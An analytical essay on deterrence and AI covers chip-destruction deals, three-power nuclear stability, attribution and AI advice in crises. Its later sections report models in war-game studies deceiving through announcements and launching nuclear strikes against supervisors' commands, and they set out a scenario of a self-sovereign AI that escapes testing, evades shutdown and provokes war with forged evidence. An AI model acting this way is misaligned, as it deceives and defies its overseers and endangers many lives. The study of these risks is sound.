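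*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and the discussion below it raise the opposite danger, that a country might carry out the threat when nobody had cheated. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both sides' chips during an unrelated dispute. The two objections differ on which country would be hurt less, but both imply that the harm would be unequal. Radar can detect missiles, but a dangerous AI project might be visible only to experts who disagree with one another, so an outsider might not be able to tell a justified response from an excuse.

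A Plan A co-author replied there that even loose bargaining, backed by open research and MACD, would be a great improvement on the present. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the cost of destruction is meant to be huge, because otherwise countries would destroy each other's chips over trade disputes. They would use ordinary diplomacy for moderate risks and MACD only to prevent something worse than economic ruin. He accepts that a new American president might one day go ahead with superintelligence, betting that the other countries would not carry out their threat. He thinks they would let this happen only if they expected it to probably turn out well, and that the world would have gained several years to prepare.

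This is a fair defense of MACD as a last resort, but it relies on governments judging the risk correctly. Kokotajlo calls bad judgment by regulators his main concern. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at around 15 percent even if the countries adopt Plan A.

### Holding back chips instead of software

Davidson would rather stop countries from building new data centers and chip factories, and let software improve slowly. If that deal failed, the countries would still have to build the data centers, which takes time. Davidson also thinks it would be easier to switch from limiting chips to limiting software than the other way round, because governments would hate to destroy valuable data centers they had built.

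*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes Davidson's criticism as constructive, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with Davidson's version. He still has two reasons to prefer his own. The first is that a government can destroy chips but cannot undo the invention of an algorithm. The second is that new kinds of software may break existing safety methods, whereas extra chips could make it practical to use designs that are less efficient but easier for people to understand. The advantage of Davidson's version for stability between states is that it does not depend on anyone being willing to wreck the world economy.

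### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Once a rival has cheated, a victim that calculates coldly will carry out its threat only if

x × p × D > C

Here x is the chance that the rival's project would ruin the victim, p is the chance that carrying out the threat would prevent that ruin, D is the loss from ruin, and C is the expected loss from carrying out the threat. The table sets D at 100 and uses invented values for p and C.

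| Threat | Cost of carrying it out (C) | Chance that it prevents ruin (p) | Chance of ruin (x) needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM, cyber sabotage | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| MAIM, missile strikes on data centers | 20 | 60% | 33% |
| MACD, when AI is a small part of the economy | 10 | 80% | 13% |
| MACD, when AI is most of the economy | 50 | 80% | 63% |
| Same, with slow detection | 50 | 40% | No chance is high enough |
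| Nuclear retaliation after a full-scale attack | Little left to lose | 0% | No chance is high enough |

Cyber sabotage is the easiest threat to carry out but the least likely to stop a determined rival. MACD is fairly believable at first, but less so as AI becomes more important to the economy. Kokotajlo wants a high threshold for destruction, but under MACD nobody sets that threshold. It rises as the economy grows, during the same years that a runaway becomes faster and more dangerous.

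Nuclear retaliation does worst by this test, because it can't bring back the victim's cities. The threat still deters because the attacker can't rule out retaliation. A victim with little left to lose might retaliate out of anger, or officers might follow orders written before the war. By Ellsberg's test, a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter if nuclear devastation is a hundred times as bad as victory is good and the attacker doesn't fear being struck first. If losing its data centers is only twice as bad for a cheat as winning the race is good, the chance has to be above 33 percent. MACD therefore needs a much more believable threat than nuclear deterrence does, and that threat has to come from a victim that still has an intact economy to protect.

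As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers of any country they catch cheating, without human approval. That would make the threat believable, but the systems would also act on their mistakes. If they had a 1 percent chance each year of wrongly detecting a violation, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would be almost 10 percent.

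## What changes with three or more powers

Most deterrence theory is about one attacker and one defender, as are most of the checks so far. But many scenarios involve three or more powers, and China's nuclear build-up is already moving the world toward having three major nuclear powers. A third power makes it harder to say how many weapons are enough, and harder for a victim to tell who attacked it.

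### Sizing an arsenal against two rivals

Schelling's missile example can be extended to three powers. In the example, a country needs to have 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. Two equal powers are safe with 200 missiles each. If three powers have 200 each, two of them could fire 400 at the third and leave it with 50. Each needs 400 to be safe from the other two, or 800 if it wants 100 left for each attacker.

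| Number of equal powers | Missiles each needs if 100 survivors deter everyone | Missiles each needs if it wants 100 survivors per rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 400 | 800 |
| 4 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

This is the worst case, in which all the rivals attack together with everything they have. Such an attack would be hard to organize, because a partner that secretly held back half its missiles could dominate the others afterwards. A power attacking alone has a similar problem. If A fires all its missiles at B, it has nothing left to deter C. The victim also has to keep a reserve, since missiles used to punish one attacker cannot deter the other. (MACD has its own version of this, because a third country could keep its data centers while two others destroyed each other's.)

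The table also covers only weapons that an attacker can find. A submarine hidden from both rivals is as safe from two as from one, unless they share what they learn. If each rival has an independent 50 percent chance of locating each of four submarines, one rival finds all four about 6 percent of the time, while two rivals that share their results find all four about 32 percent of the time.

### The debate over two nuclear peers

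The defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich argued in *The New Nuclear Age* (Foreign Affairs, 2022) that China is replacing a two-sided nuclear system with a much less stable three-sided one. In *How China's Nuclear Ambitions Will Change Deterrence* (The Economist), he describes two things that helped maintain the Cold War balance and that this change would weaken.

Two rivals can have parity, or rough equality of forces, but three powers cannot each match the other two combined. Suppose the United States, Russia and China each start with 1,550 warheads, the old treaty limit, and the United States builds up to 3,100 to match the other two together. Russia would then need 4,650 to match its two rivals, and once it had done so, China would need 7,750.

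The second is assured destruction, which requires a second-strike force large enough to devastate the attacker's society. One American estimate from the Cold War was that this would take 400 weapons against the Soviet Union, and Krepinevich expects that deterring Russia and China together would take a substantially larger force. Others reply that the United States could put half its deployed warheads on submarines. Krepinevich objects that about half the submarines may be in port at any time, and that the rest may not stay undetectable for the half century they are meant to serve.

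On those figures, a force of 1,550 warheads would have about 390 at sea. That almost meets the old standard for one enemy and is about half of what two enemies would require. But dividing the 390 between two rivals still leaves 195 for each, which is far more than enough by McGeorge Bundy's standard of one lost city.

The effect of a third power depends on what the weapons are for. A second rival adds little to the number of weapons needed if they only have to punish an attacker, but if they also have to destroy enemy missiles before launch, every new Chinese silo adds a target they must cover.

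In *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World*, Lowther and Cimbala want the United States to match the combined nuclear forces of Russia, China and North Korea, and to shrink its arsenal if theirs shrink. They accept that this could cause an arms race but think a race would harm America far less than inferiority. To reassure each rival, they suggest deploying some weapons that can reach only Russia or only China. This could work for short-range weapons, but a missile submarine can threaten both countries.

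Lowther and Cimbala worry most that one rival will exploit a war with the other, a risk the Atlantic Council also raises. In one of their scenarios, Russia uses small nuclear weapons as it loses ground in Ukraine, and China takes the opportunity to attack Taiwan. Russia and China then strike American forces overseas together. Lowther and Cimbala acknowledge that outsiders don't know how closely Moscow and Beijing coordinate their nuclear plans. They also cite a report on leaked Russian files that describe officers training for a Chinese invasion of Russia, which suggests that Russia does not fully trust China.

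Mount, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) are more skeptical in *Understanding the Two Nuclear Peer Debate*. Adam Mount argues that having to deter two adversaries does not necessarily create a new kind of problem. Hans Kristensen thinks many estimates of China's forces are too high and that China should not count as America's nuclear peer. John Warden points out that American planning will also depend on how much officials expect Russia and China to cooperate.

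The skeptics have the better case as long as submarines stay hidden. If AI exposed submarines, an arsenal's survival would depend much more on its size, and Krepinevich's worry about two rivals acting together would become serious. Some Russian analysts share his concern about an arms race. Luchina (2025), for example, warns in *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle* that a three-way race may be extremely difficult to stop.

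### Arms control after New START

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a treaty limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. Inspections had ended in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

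Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. On November 19 he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where the three declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. In 2022, the same three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement that included the goal of eventual disarmament.

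China has little reason to accept limits now. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposes that all five countries freeze the size of their forces, but that would hold China at roughly an eighth of either rival's stockpile. Equal limits would be fairer to China, but each country would face twice its own number of warheads if the other two cooperated. If the United States demanded enough warheads to match both, China and Russia would have little reason to sign. An author whose scenario includes a three-way treaty should explain which of these ratios each government accepted, and why.

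### Whether two powers are safer than several

Kenneth Waltz credited nuclear weapons with much of the long peace, but he also thought it helped that there were only two superpowers. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, a late Cold War essay, he argued that when there are two powers, each knows whom to fear and knows that nobody else will deal with the danger. With several powers, a threat may look like someone else's problem, and an aggressor can hope, as Hitler did, that its opponents won't unite.

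Alliances also work differently. In 1914 Germany needed Austria-Hungary as an ally, so it had to follow it into war. In 1956 the United States could refuse to support Britain and France when they attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, because its own survival did not depend on them. AI scenarios can be checked for similar dependence, since a power that relies on an ally's chips or models may have to support that ally in a war it would rather avoid.

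Waltz conceded that two rivals tend to overreact, but he considered miscalculation worse because he thought overreaction led at most to unnecessary weapons and perhaps limited wars. That seems too optimistic for rivals with vulnerable nuclear forces, since overreacting to a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

Deutsch and Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964) that having more powers makes the international system more stable. An enemy on one issue may be an ally on another, which makes lasting hatred less likely. Each power also has to divide its attention among several rivals, so arms races between any two of them should be slower. Waltz replied that divided attention causes miscalculation.

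In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman tested both arguments on wars between major powers from 1815 to 1965. He counted a period as two-sided when the top two powers had over half of all the major powers' capabilities. The other periods made up 34 percent of the time and had 27 percent of the wars, so wars were no more frequent when power was spread more widely. But three-quarters of the wars in those periods were large, including both world wars, compared with a quarter in two-sided periods.

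The result for alliances, however, was different. In the twentieth century, less war followed when alliances became looser and more varied, which supports Deutsch and Singer, but the nineteenth-century data showed the opposite. Wayman suggests the safest combination is two dominant powers with loose alliances. The evidence is thin, because the world wars account for much of it and nuclear weapons existed for only the last twenty years of the period.

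The best argument for having several powers in an AI race is that the weaker ones can combine against a leader. Waltz accepted that too much strength may lead other states to arm and pool their efforts. If the leader has 40 units of power and two rivals have 30 each, the leader can beat either one but not both together. The rivals could lose this advantage if the leader grows faster. If its power doubles every year and theirs grows by half, the rivals together are still ahead after one year (90 to 80) but behind after two (135 to 160), so a coalition that takes two years to negotiate would come too late. Each rival may also wait for the other to take the risk, and the leader can offer one of them a separate deal. The leader would see the coalition as the joint threat its arsenal has to survive.

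### How the pairs multiply

Any two powers might fight each other, so n powers have

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs that could go to war. The table gives each pair an invented 0.2 percent chance of war per year and treats the pairs as independent.

| Powers | Pairs | Chance of at least one war in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 10 | 63% |
| 9 | 36 | 97% |

Deutsch and Singer argue that shifting friendships make war less likely. For five powers to be as safe as two, this effect would have to cut the risk per pair by about nine-tenths, because five powers form ten pairs instead of one.

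The pairs are not equally likely to fight, however. Among today's nine nuclear-armed states, Britain and France are not going to fight each other, and North Korea has no quarrel with Pakistan. Wayman criticizes an earlier count of alliance blocs in which a bloc made up of Finland and Mongolia counted as much as NATO. Adding that bloc to ten others raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55. A better method is to list the hostile pairs and estimate a risk for each. If only three of the ten pairs among five powers are hostile, the 50-year risk is 26 percent, the same as for three powers that are all hostile to one another.

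The pairs' risks of war are also not independent, because one war can start others, as in 1914. In the extreme case, any war between two of the five powers would immediately draw in the other three. The chance of war over 50 years would then be only 10 percent, but a war would involve every pair. The expected number of pairs at war is the same as if the pairs were independent, so assuming independence overstates how often wars happen and understates how large they get.

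A third power can also prevent a war. Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* gives the example of Fashoda, a fort in Sudan that Britain and France both claimed in 1898. They could hardly fight over it while Germany stood ready to benefit.

### Attacks without a return address

Deterrence by punishment depends on attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. A missile fired from a silo reveals its owner, but one fired from a submarine may not if several countries' submarines patrol the same ocean. A cyberattack can pass through computers in other countries, and a disease may look natural. Governments were still arguing about the origin of Covid-19 years after the outbreak.

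If G is the gain from a covert attack, L the loss from punishment, and a the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, the attack is worthwhile when G > aL. Few attackers would expect nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack. If the loss from the likely punishment is only twice the gain, a must be at least 50 percent to deter the attack.

Each additional power gives the victim of an attack one more suspect. In the table, the victim finds evidence that points to power B. Strong evidence is eight times as likely to appear if B is guilty as if another power is. Weak evidence is only twice as likely, because other powers could easily plant it. In every row but the last, the victim initially suspects all the other powers equally.

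| Situation | Chance that B is guilty |
|---|---|
| Three powers, strong evidence | 89% |
| Five powers, strong evidence | 73% |
| Nine powers, strong evidence | 53% |
| Five powers, weak evidence | 40% |
| Five powers, weak evidence, but a crisis with B had already made the victim 70% sure | 82% |

The last row is the most worrying because most of the victim's confidence comes from what it believed before the attack. Anyone who wanted to frame B would therefore do best to wait for a crisis.

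### Provoking others to fight

A catalytic war is one that a third party deliberately provokes between two others. Among three powers with equal arsenals, if two use up their missiles on each other, the third has the only intact force. This gives it a strong motive to provoke such a war, although it would also risk fallout, economic collapse and discovery. Its rivals know about this motive, so they have a reason to be suspicious of any attack that seems designed to make them fight.

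A weak state may provoke a crisis, which is less risky than provoking a war, to make a stronger state come to its aid. South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear bombs before dismantling them around 1990, planned to reveal them in an emergency so that Western governments would intervene.

Opportunities for a third power to provoke two others grow even faster than the number of pairs. With only two powers there are none. With three powers there are 3 combinations of a provoker and a pair, with five there are 30, and with nine there are 252, although no power would be tempted to act on most of them.

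Ankit Panda, who writes about nuclear weapons, suggests in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026) that the third party could be an AI acting for itself. He has in mind AI systems that earn enough to pay for their own computing power and keep running without human help. They would be hard to shut down because they need not depend on one known data center. Panda thinks the first plausible case is probably getting closer, partly because AI agents escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026.

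Such an AI could provoke a conflict between nuclear powers without wanting a nuclear war or touching any nuclear system. In one of Panda's examples, two nuclear powers compete to regulate AI and begin to threaten the computers it runs on. The AI launches a cyberattack on one power and makes the other look responsible, so that both have something more urgent to deal with. It could also pay a militia to start fighting on a disputed border, or forge messages from one government to the other during a crisis.

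In a slower example, the AI poses online as a human analyst of one country's missiles and builds a perfect record until the rival's intelligence agency relies on it. During a crisis, the AI publishes false evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base. The rival concludes that it would have less warning of an attack and puts its forces on higher alert. Panda notes that this assumes the rival has no equally capable AI checking the evidence.

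Threatening retaliation would do little against such an AI, which has no territory or population to lose. It does need electricity and working computers, so a cautious AI would have reason to stop at a crisis rather than provoke a nuclear war that might destroy it too. But like a government, it could misjudge how far the crisis would go. Finding the AI might not calm the crisis either. Panda warns that a frightened government without firm proof of who was behind the AI might conclude that its adversary was controlling it.

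## Crisis decisions made with or by AI

Deterrence works by influencing whoever makes the decision. Most of the checks so far assume that the decision-maker is a person with roughly accurate information and time to think. AI could change that by supplying intelligence reports, advising leaders or acting on its own.

### What governments have promised

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. China joined the United States in saying so in November 2024. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step.

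The two analysts had argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks. Two years later, they find that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon, although some work continues, such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. The Pentagon has concentrated on AI for intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, and used it in the war with Iran. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a system that combined Anthropic's Claude with Maven, the Pentagon's software for analyzing battlefield data, and allowed commanders to generate target lists.

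For now, AI is more likely to affect a nuclear decision through ordinary military intelligence than through the launch system, and the pledges of human control don't cover intelligence. If AI assessed a warning and drafted the options, and a president had five minutes to approve one, the decision would still count as being under human control.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed the episode in September (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

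According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, whose format apparently made it look like conventional intelligence. Aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying evidence and called off the operation.

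Much of this remains unconfirmed. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Nor could it establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. Only one of the four sources said the report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

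Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept, and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required several more steps, starting with China deciding to answer the boarding with force. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, and the result was a diplomatic quarrel. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, but the earlier case suggests that a U.S.–China war was far from certain.

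The incident is better evidence that one error can be mistaken for two independent findings. Suppose 1 percent of suspicious ships carry weapons parts, and a chatbot flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. A flagged ship then has a 15 percent chance of carrying weapons parts. If a second, independent source with the same accuracy also flagged the ship, the chance would rise to 77 percent. If the second document only repeats the chatbot's finding in an official format, the chance is still 15 percent, but an officer who thinks the two are independent will act as if it were 77 percent.

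### How accurate information can mislead

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that correcting false reports would not be enough, because people respond badly even to accurate ones. They describe a survey that asked nearly 3,000 American adults about an imagined ground war with Iran that the United States could win. To end the war sooner, 31.6 percent supported a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6 percent supported one that would kill 2 million.

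Later in the survey, respondents saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but the share choosing some nuclear strike rose to 40 percent, apparently because the smaller one now looked moderate. The respondents were members of the public, not leaders, and faced no real consequences. But if leaders react at all similarly, an AI that drafts the options could influence the decision even if everything it writes is true.

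Speed adds to the problem. In a hypothetical exercise that Slovic and Lin describe, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official has to work out whether they are preparing to fire or dispersing for safety. Faster detection alerts the official sooner but doesn't reveal why the launchers are moving.

Overconfidence is most dangerous when a system reports that it has found every enemy weapon. In the first example of Ellsberg's test, a leader who saw a 20 percent chance that the rival would strike first needed about a 79 percent chance of success for striking to be better than waiting. If the system reports a 99 percent chance when the true chance is 70 percent, the leader will strike even though waiting is better.

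### When two automated systems react to each other

Automated systems could greatly speed up the spiral that Schelling described, in which each side answers the other's nervousness by acting on weaker evidence. Suppose a false alarm makes country A's system raise its alert by one step. Country B's system answers each step with b steps of its own, and A's system answers each of those with a steps. If ab is below 1, A's alert rises in total by

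1 / (1 − ab)

With a and b both at 0.5, the false alarm raises A's alert by 1.3 steps. With both at 0.9, the increase is 5.3 steps, and with both at 1 or above, the alert keeps rising until it reaches the maximum or someone intervenes. If each round takes one second, 60 rounds pass in a minute. Human governments can fall into this cycle too, but each round takes them hours or days, which leaves time for a telephone call.

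Stock markets had an accident of this kind on May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped push a leading American share index down by about 9 percent. An automatic five-second halt on a futures exchange helped stop the fall, and the index regained most of the loss within the hour. Two rival armies have no shared authority that could impose a similar halt, so they would have to agree on one beforehand, such as an alert level above which only people may act.

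### What models do in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, run eight invented countries for 14 turns. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally turned to violent or nuclear escalation. The same paper describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands.

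Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

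| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Here, tactical weapons are those used on the battlefield, and a strategic strike is one that hits the enemy's homeland. The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program escalated an already extreme choice.

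Nuclear threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model made even a small concession, although eight of the available options were concessions or forms of surrender.

For testing an AI adviser, the most important result is how much GPT-5.2's behavior changed under a deadline. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that its opponents exploited it, but under one, its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic attack. The sample is small, and chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 0 of 4 and 6 of 8 about 6 percent of the time. The scenarios also changed along with the deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

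Payne's models faced possible retaliation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested restraint rather than deterrence by having nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against a rival that could not strike back. The instructions emphasized winning and did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 chose to launch in at least 83 percent of runs in every condition, even when their country was certain to win anyway. Claude Opus 4.6, working in English, never launched when its country was level or ahead, but launched in 90 percent of runs when its country would otherwise lose.

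Small changes in wording had large effects. When its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English raised the rate to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent.

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, half of them about crises, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North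 Korea.

### What a game without real stakes can show

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games. The two studies measured different things, so the large gap between their results is not necessarily a disagreement. Payne's games had a winner, lasted many turns and gave the models roles such as a risk-tolerant leader, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. A model may also treat a fictional crisis as a game to win, and the experiments cannot show how it would behave if it had evidence that the crisis was real.

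One test of a model's crisis advice is not enough, because the advice can depend on the deadline, the language, the country the model is advising and chance. A government that tested its model only on slow crises could badly misjudge how the model would behave in a fast one. Repeated use also makes rare advice likely to appear at some point. If a model chooses a nuclear option in 8 percent of hard cases, a staff that consults it in 20 separate hard cases has an 81 percent chance of getting that advice at least once.

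OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than those tested in these studies. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, came after GPT-5.2. Newer models may be more restrained but also more persuasive when they are wrong, so the tests need repeating for each new model.

### How AI could make a crisis safer

AI could either lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. If a missile arrives in ten minutes and people need six to assess the warning, a leader has four minutes to decide. If AI can assess it in one minute, the leader has nine. This makes a crisis safer only if the government uses the extra time to think instead of planning to launch sooner. AI could also compare data from more independent sensors than a human crew can, and so reject more false alarms. However, it would have little data on real attacks to learn from, because there have been so few.

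An AI adviser might also help governments understand each other. In one of Payne's games, Claude recognized that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming first strike, and it de-escalated. An adviser that reliably raised this possibility would be useful to any government. But in another game, Claude recognized a similar spiral and escalated anyway.

Clearer bargaining is the least certain benefit. Fearon's account of war suggests that AI could help if it gave both sides the same honest estimate of who would win. But the models in Payne's games often used announcements to deceive. Claude did what it announced 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at the middle levels it went further than announced 70 percent of the time. AI negotiators, like human ones, would probably need some outside check on their honesty.

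### Whether a superintelligence could be deterred

Punishment deters a decision-maker only if it threatens something the decision-maker values. It can still deter an AI that does not fear destruction, as long as the AI needs its computers to achieve its goals. The table applies Ellsberg's test to four decision-makers that see no risk of being struck first. The numbers for the AIs are invented.

| Decision-maker | Gain from a successful strike (G) | Loss from retaliation (L) | Success rate needed |
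|---|---|---|---|
| Government that values its cities | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| AI with surviving copies in other countries | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Same AI, if it expects to win later anyway | 0.1 | 2 | 95% |
| AI that loses nothing when its state is destroyed | 1 | 0 | Any chance at all |

An AI that reliably pursues its government's aims belongs in the first row, even if it is indifferent to its own survival, because a rival can still threaten the cities its government wants to protect. The third row shows that a patient AI may be easier to deter than an impatient one. But a superintelligence might be unusually good at predicting whether a victim would retaliate, which could make bluffs less effective.

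**Commitments to retaliate.** A government has little to gain from revenge once its cities are destroyed, but it could build an AI to retaliate anyway. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. This adds little when the threat is already strong, since even a 1 percent chance of nuclear retaliation can be enough to deter. Like Davidson's automatic strikes on data centers, automatic retaliation could also be triggered by mistake. A 0.1 percent chance of mistaken retaliation each year adds up to about 5 percent over 50 years.

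Two AIs that can both make binding commitments could also end up in a war that neither wanted. Each gains by committing first to a demand, because the other must then choose between giving in and fighting. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they fight. Credibility did not guarantee peace in Payne's games either. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, though all four players were highly credible. One game of each kind isn't enough to show which result is typical.

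**AIs with other aims.** The hardest case is an AI that controls a state's weapons but does not share the state's aims. A rival's threat to the state's cities may not deter an AI that does not care about them. Two such AIs might even deter each other while both act against the people they are supposed to serve, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

Deterrence by denial still works against these AIs because it does not depend on what an attacker values. A superintelligence cannot destroy a submarine it cannot find, or fire its own state's missiles if it cannot send a valid launch order. The launch barrier holds only if crews can recognize a forged order and the AI cannot persuade the people whose approval it needs. Besides preventing accidents, keeping humans in control of launch leaves the decision with people who can be deterred.
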